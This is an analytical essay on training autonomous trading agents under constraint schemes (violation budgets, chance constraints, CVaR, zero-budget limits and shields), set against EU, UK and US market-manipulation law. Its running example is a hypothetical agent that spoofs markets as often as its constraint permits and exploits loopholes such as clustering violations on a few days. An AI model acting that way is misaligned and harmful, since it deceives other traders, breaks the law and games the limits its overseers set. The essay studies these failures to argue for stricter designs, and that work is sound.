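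Once the algorithm is trading, the firm must monitor all its activity for signs of manipulation with an automated system. The system must be able to replay past orders and produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual. The firm must be able to cancel all its open orders immediately. It must have a throttle that disables an algorithm after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated staff member turns it back on. Every year it must write a validation report on its algorithms and controls, have senior management approve the report, and fix any deficiencies.

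The best evidence for the tolerance view is the surveillance rule, which requires the firm to review each year how well its system minimises false alarms and missed cases. This implies that the system will miss some. But the numerical limits in RTS 6 apply to things that are lawful in themselves, such as orders and positions, and none applies to acts of manipulation.

A firm with a positive budget would also find it awkward to comply. An agent that spoofs within its budget arguably does not behave in an unintended manner, since it does what the firm trained it to do, but it would break the rules of any venue that bans spoofing. The firm would probably also have to report each spoof that its surveillance caught. With the example's perfect detector, that would mean 12 or 13 reports about its own agent in an average year, and the firm would have to explain in its validation report why it had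 not fixed the cause.

The American rule for securities is more general. Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or an alternative trading system, including those that provide this access to customers. The adopting release, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), requires them to establish, document and maintain controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to limit financial exposure. SEC staff say the controls must also ensure compliance with regulatory requirements. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* defines those requirements as all the federal securities laws and exchange rules that apply in connection with market access, which include the bans on manipulation. Each firm's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply with the rule.

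The "reasonably designed" standard applies to the controls a firm must build, so a firm could meet it and still have a trader or an agent that manipulates the market. But a control hardly seems reasonably designed to ensure compliance with a ban if its designers set it to allow 12.5 breaches a year for profit.

In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's securities regulator, published a briefing for the national authorities that supervise algorithmic trading. As summarised in Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, the authorities should assess how firms cover AI in their annual self-assessments, and firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A firm that trained its agent with a violation budget could hardly give that explanation without mentioning the budget's size. This supports the argument from honesty, though it also means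 that the regulator would learn the size.

### Whether precautions excuse a breach

A firm with excellent controls can still be liable for manipulation. MAR treats manipulation and poor controls as separate infringements. Under the 2014 text, the maximum fine for a company must be at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover for manipulation, and at least €2.5 million or 2% for breaching Article 16.

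Where the drafters wanted controls to protect a company, they said so. Under Article 9(1), a company that holds inside information is not presumed to have used it if effective internal barriers kept the information from the person who decided to trade and the company did nothing to influence that person. Articles 12 to 15 give no similar protection to a company accused of manipulation.

Precautions mainly affect the penalty. Article 31 of MAR requires regulators to consider all relevant circumstances, including the gravity and duration of the infringement, the firm's degree of responsibility, its profit, its cooperation, its previous infringements and its measures to prevent a repeat. The article does not separately list precautions taken beforehand, but a regulator could count them under the degree of responsibility. A firm that kept its budget above zero after a first infringement would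 have trouble showing that it had tried to prevent a second.

The FCA's penalty policy is in chapter 6 of its Decision Procedure and Penalties Manual (DEPP 6). To calculate a firm's fine, the FCA usually starts with 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the revenue from the relevant part of the business, depending on how serious the breach was. It is more likely to choose a lower level if the breach was negligent or inadvertent, or if there is little or no evidence of wider weakness at the firm. It is more likely to choose one of the upper two levels if the breach was deliberate or reckless, or revealed serious weaknesses in the firm's controls. The FCA then adjusts the figure for other factors, such as the firm's cooperation.

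British law once gave precautions more weight. Section 123(2) of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 barred a penalty if there were reasonable grounds to be satisfied that the person had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid committing market abuse. The section that replaced it when MAR took effect in July 2016 contains no such bar.

In the United States, a broker accused of failing to supervise someone has a defence under section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act if it followed procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect violations, as far as practicable. The defence applies only to the charge of poor supervision. For manipulation itself, American prosecutors and regulators also have to prove a state of mind, so a genuine accident may not be an offence because an element of the offence is missing. It is much harder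 to call a spoof an accident when an agent committed it because its training rewarded it.

### The Delaney clause

American courts have already considered whether a flat ban contains an unwritten exception for very small risks. The Delaney clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958, barred regulators from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Congress extended it to colour additives in 1960. The clause set no minimum risk, and as scientists became able to detect smaller risks, regulators looked for ways to avoid applying it.

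In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court in Washington considered two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. The Food and Drug Administration had approved them because it put a user's lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. The agency relied on the principle that agencies may overlook trivial matters unless Congress has written a rigid rule. The court accepted the principle but held that Congress had written such a rule here, based on the statutory clause's wording and history.

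*Les v. Reilly* (1992) concerned four pesticides that could remain in processed food. The Environmental Protection Agency had found that they caused cancer but allowed them because it considered the risk negligible. Another federal appeals court overturned that decision and said any change was up to Congress. Congress changed the law in 1996. It took pesticide residues out of the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

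The same reasoning applies to a firm that claims its agent spoofs too rarely to matter. If food safety agencies could not add an exception for negligible risks to a flat ban, a trading firm has even less authority to add one to the ban on manipulation. The agencies also wanted to allow only a remote chance that someone would be harmed, whereas the example agent, which spoofs on 5% of days, is almost certain to break the law within a year.

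The comparison is limited because the Delaney clause governed the approval of products in advance, so a substance could fail even if it never harmed anyone. The bans on manipulation apply to what people do in the market. A rule like the Delaney clause would forbid deploying any agent with some chance of manipulating the market, and neither MAR nor the US statutes contains one. Applied to people, such a rule would bar all traders, since any of them might manipulate the market. The cases therefore support the claim that a rare spoof is still a breach, but they do not show that a firm breaks the law by deploying an imperfect agent.

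They also have no authority in Europe, where courts give more weight to a law's purpose and to proportionality. And they concerned what an agency may formally approve, whereas a regulator can decide that one small spoof isn't worth pursuing without declaring it lawful.

### What regulators said in 2026

Regulators discussed autonomous trading agents at length in 2026, mostly whether they could destabilise markets. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech, *Agents of change*, that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond in the same way to the same events could make a crisis worse, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. Breeden suggested studying "kill switches" that could limit or stop trading across a whole market,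 and thought it unrealistic for a human to check everything an agent does.

Breeden also asked whether "agents' objective functions could incorporate public policy objectives". This part of the speech comes closest to violation budgets, because a constraint on manipulation is one way to build such an objective into training. But Breeden did not say what form this should take, and did not mention market manipulation or a tolerable rate of violations.

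The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns in its overall summary that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them. It links this mainly to cyber and operational risks. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee looked at how agents might affect markets when many of them react to similar information. The Bank's overall summary does not discuss manipulation or set an acceptable rate for it.

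In the United States, the CFTC held a public forum on 28 October. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) describes one session on how advanced AI might change derivatives markets and another on agents that trade on someone's behalf. The second session was to cover whether and how the CFTC's existing rules apply to such agents. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reports that the agenda proposed no new rule. EconoTimes did not list a tolerated rate of violations among the topics.

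The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, addressed manipulation more directly in an April report described in TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026). The AFM warned that AI trading systems can contribute to manipulation without explicit coordination. It had also told firms to cover AI in that year's RTS 6 self-assessment. A Dutch firm that had trained an agent with a positive budget would have had to decide in that assessment whether to call the budget a tolerance or a deficiency to remedy.

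## Whether chance constraints close the gap

An expected-cost constraint limits only the average number of violations, however they cluster. A chance constraint limits how often the agent may have a bad day. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give its general form, which in the notation used here is

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C > \xi) \le \delta.$$

$C$ is the day's total cost, $\xi$ is the highest acceptable total, and $\delta$ is the largest share of days on which the agent may exceed it. With $\xi = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the agent must stay at or below two recorded violations on at least 99% of days.

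For a ban on manipulation, the natural choice is $\xi = 0$, which makes the left-hand side the probability that the agent commits any violation during the day. "No spoofing on 95% of days" sounds closer to the law than "0.05 spoofs a day on average". Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) make a similar case for chance constraints in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. They object that a CMDP can accept violations in every episode if the total stays under the threshold, although a self-driving car should not have even one collision. Ideally, they say, every run would be safe, but they settle for a high probability of safety because a guarantee for every run is too ambitious.

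The limit has to cover the whole day. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez also list a much weaker version that limits the probability of a violation at each step. If an agent acts 1,000 times a day and each action has an independent 0.1% chance of being a violation, about 63% of days will contain at least one violation.

### How a firm would train one

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards and costs step by step, but a chance constraint limits the probability that any violation occurs during the whole day. Training with such a constraint therefore takes some preparation.

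The first step is to add to the agent's state a count of the violations the system has recorded since the market opened, because current prices and orders do not contain that information. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) adds a number that starts at the cost limit and falls with each cost. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) also tracks the remaining budget, rounding the starting budget down and each cost up so that rounding errors can only make the test stricter.

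The next step is to replace the cost signal with one that is 0 during the day and, at the close, 1 if the total exceeded $\xi$ and 0 otherwise. Its average is the probability of exceeding the limit. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) gets the same result by assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation and 0 to any later one.

After that the usual Lagrangian works:

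$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{P}_\pi(C > \xi) - \delta\big).$$

One of Chow and colleagues' algorithms updates the multiplier $\lambda$ after every episode. The multiplier rises by an amount proportional to $1-\delta$ if the episode exceeded the limit and falls by an amount proportional to $\delta$ if it did not. With $\delta = 0.05$, nineteen episodes within the limit cancel the effect of one that exceeds it, so the multiplier settles only when about one episode in twenty exceeds the limit.

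A chance constraint is thus a violation budget with a different cost signal. The unit is a day with at least one violation, and the budget is $\delta$. The complementary slackness argument still applies, so if violations are profitable, the best policy uses all of $\delta$.

Experiments show the same tendency. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to follow a randomly moving particle as closely as possible without colliding with it more than a set number of times. They required it to stay within that limit in at least 85% of episodes. The share of episodes within the limit settled just above 85%, and the episodes that exceeded it earned more reward. Belzner and Wirsing count this as a success because they wanted as much reward as the requirement allowed.

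In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a policy for simulated vehicles. Learning is slow when a signal arrives only at the end of a run, so they first trained the policy with a very large multiplier, which generally made it safer than required. They then adjusted the multiplier until the policy was only about as safe as the constraint demanded. A trading firm that used this method would first train an agent that hardly ever manipulates the market, then train it to manipulate about as much as the constraint allows.

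### What an expected budget already guarantees

If costs are whole numbers and the firm does not discount them, an expected budget of 0.05 already implies a chance constraint with $\delta = 0.05$. Let $\mathbf{1}\{C \ge 1\}$ be 1 on days with at least one violation and 0 on other days. It can never be larger than $C$ itself, because a day with one violation has 1 on both sides and a day with more has a larger number on the right. Taking averages gives

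$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge 1) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{C \ge 1\}\big] \le \mathbb{E}[C] \le 0.05.$$

This is a case of Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity reaches a level $m$ with probability at most its mean divided by $m$. The result doesn't hold with discounting. If violations come late enough in the day to count for only 0.37 each, an agent could commit one on about 13.5% of days and still have an expected discounted cost of 0.05.

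The converse fails even without discounting. Under $\mathbb{P}(C > 0) \le 0.05$, the example agent's first spoof of the day turns a clean day into a bad one, and the other nine make no difference to the constraint. The most profitable policy is therefore to spoof ten times on 5% of days and never on the rest. An honest day earns 10 and a day with ten spoofs earns 210, so average profit is

$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 210 = 20,$$

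and the agent averages 0.5 spoofs a day, or 125 a year. With an expected budget of 0.05 it would commit 12.5 a year and earn 11 a day. The constraint that sounded closer to the law permits ten times as much manipulation.

Criminologists would recognise the problem that a thief who faces the same penalty for stealing a lamb or a sheep may as well take the sheep. American law avoids this by letting the CFTC seek a penalty for each violation.

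Chen and colleagues prove a general limit on how much the reward can differ between the two kinds of constraint. In the trading example, with ten opportunities to spoof each day, the chance constraint can add at most 9 a day to profit, and it adds exactly 9. Chen and colleagues present the extra reward as an advantage, and in many problems it is one. Lu and Yi compared the constraints on a simulated power network with a battery, where a violation meant overloading the transmission lines too much. The chance constraint raised the best achievable return by only 0.2% over a stricter expected-cost limit. In the trading example the gain is 82%, and all of it comes from deceiving other traders.

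### Limiting how bad a bad day can be

A chance constraint has a counterpart in finance called value at risk, or VaR. The VaR of the daily cost at the 95% level is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below on at least 95% of days. Requiring $\mathbb{P}(C > \xi) \le 0.05$ is the same as requiring that this VaR be at most $\xi$. As Chow and colleagues note, VaR does not measure how far the cost exceeds that number on the remaining days. The agent that spoofs ten times on 5% of days has a 95% VaR of zero.

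Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, fills this gap by averaging the cost over the worst days, here the worst 5%. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95}(C) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(C-\nu,\,0)]}{0.05}\right\},$$

and the same agent has a CVaR of 10. To train with a CVaR limit, the algorithm learns the number $\nu$ along with the policy and the multiplier.

Chow and colleagues tested both constraints on a simulated buyer who must decide when to purchase a good whose price doubles or halves at each step. The buyer's total cost was to stay below 3 with 95% confidence. An actor-critic algorithm met the chance constraint with a VaR of 2.3, but its CVaR was 4.0, worse than the 3.3 of the same type of algorithm trained without a constraint. With a CVaR constraint, its CVaR fell to 2.2. A chance constraint does not penalize how far costs exceed the limit, but it does not always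 leave a bad tail, since a second type of algorithm did well with either constraint.

A firm can also cap the number of violations per day. The table gives the most profitable policy for the example agent under several combinations.

| Constraint | Most profitable policy | Spoofs per year | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 0.05$ | 0.05 spoofs a day on average | 12.5 | 11 |
| $\mathbb{P}(C>0) \le 0.05$ | Ten spoofs on 5% of days | 125 | 20 |
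| $\mathbb{P}(C>0) \le 0.05$, at most one spoof a day | One spoof on 5% of days | 12.5 | 11 |
| CVaR at most 0.5 | 0.025 spoofs a day on average | 6.25 | 10.5 |
| CVaR at most 1 | One spoof every day | 250 | 30 |

The last two rows show that a small change in the CVaR limit can have a large effect. If the worst 5% of days average less than one spoof, some of them must have none, so all the better days must have none either. With a limit of 1 or more, the agent can spoof once every day, because its worst 5% of days then average exactly one spoof. A firm that uses CVaR to limit a count of offences should keep the limit below 1 or add a chance constraint.

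Schmid and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to count only the cost of successful runs so that failure is no longer rewarded. In their first example, one action has no cost and always fails, while another has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the policy must succeed with probability 0.25, it minimizes average cost by choosing each action with equal probability, which means failing on purpose half the time. Similarly, when a simulated delivery robot had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6, the standard method lowered the average cost by letting the robot give up near the start on many runs. In the simplest of four environments, failed runs had an average cost of 0.96 and successful ones 16.38. When only successful runs counted towards the cost, the robot stopped giving up deliberately and failed only when it took a risky route and was unlucky.

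For the trading agent, the equivalent would be to count a day's profit only if the day had no violations. The example agent then earns 10 on a clean day and nothing on any other, so it never spoofs, whatever $\delta$ the firm has set. But real traders also have losing days, and if a violation cancels the day's result, an agent heading for a loss gains by committing one. Schmid and colleagues noticed the same problem with high-cost runs, which their method handles by also disregarding safe runs whose cost is too high. A trading firm could instead count all losses and cancel only the gains from days with a violation.

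### Violations per episode in a survival game

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, August 2026) measured how far averages can hide the distribution of violations. The study used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights or avoids creatures. It defined three rules that the agent benefits from breaking. The rules forbade killing harmless animals, harvesting more than eight units of wood, and attacking hostile creatures from a distance.

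The study compared four ways of training. The first subtracted a penalty for each violation and, in some versions, also ended the episode. The second varied the weight on violations in a weighted sum, and the third used an expected-cost budget with a Lagrange multiplier. The fourth judged each episode separately. The game score counted almost in full while the episode stayed within a stated number of violations and for almost nothing after that, and each violation also carried a small penalty. The study used 183 training runs of a billion steps each, then counted every violation in about 2,400 test episodes for each setting.

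The four methods were indistinguishable by average score and average violations, but they differed when agents with similar scores were compared under the rule against killing animals.

| Training method | Average score | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode limit of one | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Expected-cost budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
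| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

An agent with no constraint scored 37.1 and killed at least one animal in 95% of episodes. The gap between the first two methods was wider under the wood rule, where the agent with the per-episode limit committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with the expected-cost budget. Singh and colleagues also checked whether the per-episode agent did better only because it could see its running total. They gave the same information to an agent trained on a weighted sum, and its worst episodes hardly improved.

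These results support counting violations per day, but they are weaker evidence for chance constraints. None of the four methods was a chance constraint, and the researchers used CVaR only to evaluate the agents. Each setting had three random seeds, and one run under the wood rule collapsed. Under the rule against killing, the difference between 0.4% and 1.3% is also small. The budget agent had been trained to meet an average, so it was not trained to stop at one violation.

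The best agent almost always kept to its limit of one kill, but it killed at least one animal in about half of its episodes (the paper gives 48% in one place and 56% in another). For a trading firm, the second result matters more, because each of those episodes would be an offence under a law that forbids the first violation. A stricter version with no allowance almost never killed, but its score fell to 30.9.

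### How much testing a small probability needs

Choosing $\delta$ does not show that a trained agent meets it. To certify $\delta = 0.05$ with 95% confidence, a firm needs 59 independent days in a row without a violation. In general, the number of days needed is about $3/\delta$.

Belzner and Wirsing make confidence part of the requirement, so the firm must state both how often a day must be clean and how sure it must be of that. Their test starts by treating every possible share of clean days as equally plausible and updates after each day. After $s$ clean days and $v$ bad ones, the belief about that share follows a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $v+1$. For 95% confidence that at least 95% of days are clean, 58 clean days with no bad ones are enough, nearly the same number as before.

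An agent that uses its whole allowance will usually fail such a test. If it spoofs on 5% of days, it has less than a 5% chance of getting through 59 days without a spoof. The firm can train the agent to a stricter standard than it wants to certify, or it can test for far longer. Lu and Yi's procedure does both. It tests the finished policy on fresh runs and accepts it only if the observed violation rate is below $\delta$ by a margin. A narrow margin requires many runs. By their formula, the firm would need 73,778 test days, or 295 years of trading, to reliably accept an agent that spoofs on 4% of days, with $\delta = 0.05$ and 95% confidence.

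Only a simulator can supply that many, so the certificate covers only the simulated market. Live tests would be more convincing, but any spoofing they recorded would be real. Real trading days are also not independent, because a volatile week can lead an agent to spoof every day.

### The word "likely" in MAR

The best legal argument for chance constraints is that European law defines manipulation partly in terms of probability. Article 12 of MAR covers orders that give, or are "likely" to give, false or misleading signals. A defender of chance constraints could therefore argue that a firm does what the law requires if it keeps the probability of a violation very low.

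British and German sources suggest that the required probability can be fairly low. In a 2014 case about the banker Ian Hannam, the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the FCA's decisions, held that "likely" means a real, not fanciful, prospect, according to Slaughter and May's *Upper Tribunal finds against Ian Hannam* (2014). Mondaq's *Inside information and market abuse* adds that the tribunal refused to equate the word with "more probable than not". The case was about whether inside information would affect a share price, so this reading may not apply to orders. *Sending false or misleading signals*, guidance from the German regulator BaFin, similarly says that a specific risk of deceiving a reasonable investor is enough, though it is discussing misleading information.

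But Article 12 concerns how likely an order is to mislead once somebody has placed it, while the chance constraint limits how likely the agent is to place such an order. Suppose a spoof has a 60% chance of misleading other traders, and the agent places one on 5% of days. The evening before, the chance that the agent will mislead anyone with a spoof the next day is 3%. Once it has placed the order, the chance is 60%, which is the figure that matters under Article 12.

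A trader cannot answer a spoofing case by showing that such orders were rare, as the Upper Tribunal's 2025 decision in *Lopez Gonzalez Sheth Urra v The FCA* illustrates. Three traders had placed large orders for Italian government bond futures while they had small orders on the opposite side of the book. The tribunal considered, among other issues, whether the large orders gave other participants a false or misleading signal, and whether they were part of an abusive scheme or a legitimate strategy. It found against the traders, who, according to the FCA, received fines of between £57,600 and £223,400 for trading over two months in 2016. The relevant law was the British predecessor of Article 12, which was similar in essence, as Linklaters' *Upper Tribunal turns trader in its latest landmark spoofing case* explains.

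The word "likely" also widens this part of the definition to include orders that had a real prospect of misleading but fooled nobody. The word "gives" covers any order that does mislead, however unlikely that result was. Neither word permits a certain number of misleading orders a year. The argument is even weaker in the United States, where the spoofing provision of the Commodity Exchange Act depends on the intent to cancel and does not mention a likely effect.

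### Small risks that add up

A probability threshold for each act has another problem, which the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith describe in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Under an absolutist theory, some acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever good they would do. Jackson and Smith ask how such a theory should apply when the person acting does not know whether an act is forbidden.

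In one example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to prevent it is to shoot the skier. If the skier is trying to kill the ten, the absolutist theory allows the shot as a defence of others. If the skier is innocent, the theory forbids it. Forbidding the shot whenever the skier might be innocent would be far too strict, because there is nearly always some chance of innocence. So the absolutist seems to need a threshold, and may shoot only if the probability that the skier is innocent is below it.

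Suppose two skiers on two slopes each threaten a different group of ten. The threshold is 5%, and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot passes the test on its own, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is $1 - 0.96^2$, or 7.8%, so shooting both fails it. Under the theory, each shot is permissible but taking both is not, even though a person who takes both does nothing beyond taking each one.

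Small risks on individual orders can add up to a large daily risk. If "likely" meant a chance of at least 5%, an agent could place fifty orders a day, each with an independent 4% chance of misleading other traders. Every order would pass, but at least one would mislead someone on 87% of days. Daily risks add up too. An agent that meets $\delta = 0.05$ every day has a 66% chance of at least one violation in a month of 21 trading days, if the days are independent. To hold the chance to 5% over a whole year, the firm would need a daily $\delta$ of about 0.0002. Certifying that would take 14,600 trading days without a violation, or 58 years.

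Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately. Absolute prohibitions protect individuals, they argue, so there is no reason to add the risk to one skier to the risk to another. On their view, shooting both skiers is permissible if shooting each one is. This reply applies less well to market manipulation, because the ban protects the market as a whole. Many of the same traders are also there every day, so even the risk to each trader adds up.

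Another possible reply is to treat the series as the act, so that the threshold applies to both shots together. The drawback is that whether the second shot is allowed then depends on whether the person has already taken the first. Market abuse law can accommodate this, since both American and European rules sometimes apply to a series of trades as a whole. A firm that set its threshold order by order could not assume that a regulator would also assess each order separately.

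Sergio Tenenbaum argues in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017) that knowingly doing a forbidden thing and taking a risk of doing it are different kinds of action, and that each needs its own rule. He rejects deriving the rule about risk by multiplying the rule for cases where the outcome is certain by a probability. Trading law similarly bans manipulation outright and deals with the risk of it through separate duties to test, monitor and control.

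A chance constraint treats uncertainty about whether an act is a violation the same way as uncertainty about whether the agent will commit one. Jackson and Smith's absolutist must decide whether to shoot a skier without knowing whether the skier is innocent. When the example agent spoofs ten times in a day, it is clearly spoofing, and the only uncertainty beforehand was whether it would do so that day. The agent is more like someone who knows that the skier is innocent and rolls a twenty-sided die to decide whether to shoot. A threshold for doubtful cases would not excuse that shot. At most, it could help a firm with orders whose effect is really in doubt, but the constraint $\mathbb{P}(C > 0) \le \delta$ gives the agent the same allowance for those orders as for deliberate spoofs.

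## Whether zero-budget and almost-sure constraints close the gap

A chance constraint still allows some violations, because $\delta$ acts as a budget. The obvious response is to set the allowance to zero. If the law permits no manipulation, the firm can train its agent under the constraint $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le 0$, without choosing a number of offences to accept in exchange for profit.

### At zero, the constraints are the same

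An average of zero sounds like a weaker promise than "never", but for a cost that cannot be negative the two are identical. If $\mathbb{P}(C = 0) = 1$, then plainly $\mathbb{E}[C] = 0$. In the other direction, if $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 0$, Markov's inequality gives, for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge \varepsilon) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\varepsilon} \le 0,$$

and a cost with no chance of reaching any positive level is zero with probability one.

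The chance constraint $\mathbb{P}(C > 0) \le \delta$ also becomes this condition when $\delta = 0$, so the expected-cost, chance and almost-sure constraints allow the same policies at zero. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) states the equivalence for a damage signal that is 0 or 1. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) proves a version for discounted costs. Discounting makes no difference because it shrinks a positive cost but never to zero. An afternoon spoof therefore breaks the constraint just as a morning one does, and the agent cannot concentrate its violations in a few very bad days.

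The equivalence fails if costs can be negative. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) uses negative costs to represent a car refuelling. A trading firm might similarly assign a cost of, say, $-0.01$ to every order its agent leaves open until filled. A hundred such orders would offset one spoof, and the average cost would still be zero.

With a perfect detector, a zero budget gives the firm what it wants, because the example agent never spoofs and earns 10 a day. It is harder to know whether a real agent can reach zero violations while still trading, and whether it can learn to do so.

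### Limits that hold with probability one

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) treat positive limits as well in a companion paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. Each step of their problem produces a damage signal $D_t$ of 0 or 1, and no run may contain more than $\Delta$ units of damage:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big(\sum_t D_t \le \Delta\Big) = 1.$$

As in training with a chance constraint, the first step is to add the remaining budget to the agent's state. Next, the method computes $k^*(s,a)$, the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain of staying within the limit. It satisfies

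$$k^*(s,a) = \max_{s'}\Big[\mathbf{1}_d(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k^*(s',a')\Big].$$

The maximum runs over every next state $s'$ with positive probability, and $\mathbf{1}_d$ is 1 if the move to $s'$ could cause damage. The formula takes a minimum over the next action and a maximum over the next state because the agent chooses its own actions but not what the market does. The algorithm starts with every $k^*$ at zero, applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing, and then bars any action whose $k^*$ exceeds the remaining budget.

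Suppose the detector records a violation when a large offer disappears just after the agent's purchase on the other side of the book. At that moment, cancelling the offer needs a budget of 1, and leaving it open needs 0. Placing the offer therefore needs 0 too, because the agent can always leave it open. Now suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the firm's risk system will cancel every open order at that moment. Leaving the offer open then needs a budget of 1, and so does placing it. An agent with a budget of zero can therefore never place a large offer, even if the chance were one in a billion.

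Castellano and colleagues illustrate the difference from an expected budget with an agent that has two actions. Going left earns 1 and causes one unit of damage. Going right ends the episode. With an expected budget of 5, the best policy that looks only at the current state goes left with probability $5/6$ each time, which averages five moves to the left. The chance of more than five is

$$(5/6)^6 \approx 0.33,$$

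so about a third of episodes exceed 5 units of damage, and about 2.6% reach 20 or more. Under the almost-sure limit $\Delta = 5$, the agent goes left exactly five times and then right. No episode exceeds the limit, and the average reward is still 5.

In this example, an almost-sure constraint thus removes the bad episodes without reducing the reward. But the agent now causes five units of damage in every episode, whereas under the expected budget it caused none in a sixth of them. Likewise, if spoofing were profitable, a trading agent with an almost-sure limit of five spoofs a day would spoof five times every day.

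### How hard the best policy is to compute

McMahan and Zhu study anytime constraints, which require the running total of costs to stay within the budget at every moment with probability one. If costs are never negative, the total never falls, so this is the same as an almost-sure limit on the day's total. McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows manageably with its size.

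Their proof uses the knapsack problem, the task of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. At each step the agent can take an item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost, or leave it. This needs only one state, two actions and no randomness. The problem is hard even with a budget of 1, since weights can be fractions. With two or more constraints, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard.

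These results are less discouraging for a ban than they look, because the difficulty lies in fitting costs of different sizes into a positive budget, and no positive cost fits into a budget of zero. If the firm has a model of the market, it can work backwards from the market close and remove every action that might cause a violation or lead to a state with no safe actions. This leaves an ordinary unconstrained problem. McMahan and Zhu describe avoiding dangerous states, with costs of 0 or 1 and a budget of zero, as a special case of the expected-cost problem, which is much easier to solve.

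Researchers have since made progress on positive budgets too. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2025) presents an efficient method that handles any number of constraints, including chance constraints, but may exceed their limits by a small amount. If every violation counts as 1, a policy that exceeds an almost-sure limit by less than 1 does not exceed it at all. Computing time is therefore not the main obstacle to a zero budget.

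### Removing actions before the agent takes them

A zero budget for the day is also a ban at every step. More generally, Wachi and colleagues prove that an almost-sure limit on the total is equivalent to limiting each step to whatever budget remains. A budget that starts at zero stays at zero, so the agent may take only zero-cost actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to positive budgets, using the budget and time remaining to set a limit on the next action.

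The firm can enforce a ban on individual steps by removing the forbidden actions instead of penalizing them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a shield as software that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. If the agent picks from a list, the shield can be a mask that hides unsafe entries. If it picks a quantity, such as an order size, the shield can replace an unsafe quantity with a permitted one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a rule that gives the allowed actions for each state and leaves the agent's choice unchanged if it is one of them.

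A shield can filter a finished agent's orders before they reach the exchange, but the agent can also train with the shield in place. Training then finds the most profitable policy among those the shield allows, and spoofing earns nothing because the shield blocks it. The textbook adds that the agent should learn from the action the system executed, not only from the one the agent proposed. Otherwise training could credit a blocked spoof with the profit from the order that replaced it.

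*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a grid world where an agent can slip into lava. The software computed the risk of every action in every state and hid the actions riskier than a set threshold. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, agents scored well early in training and had few violations. An agent without a shield also reached a reasonable score but kept violating the safety rule throughout training. In a second environment, the researchers set the threshold to zero and computed the shield assuming a worst-case adversary.

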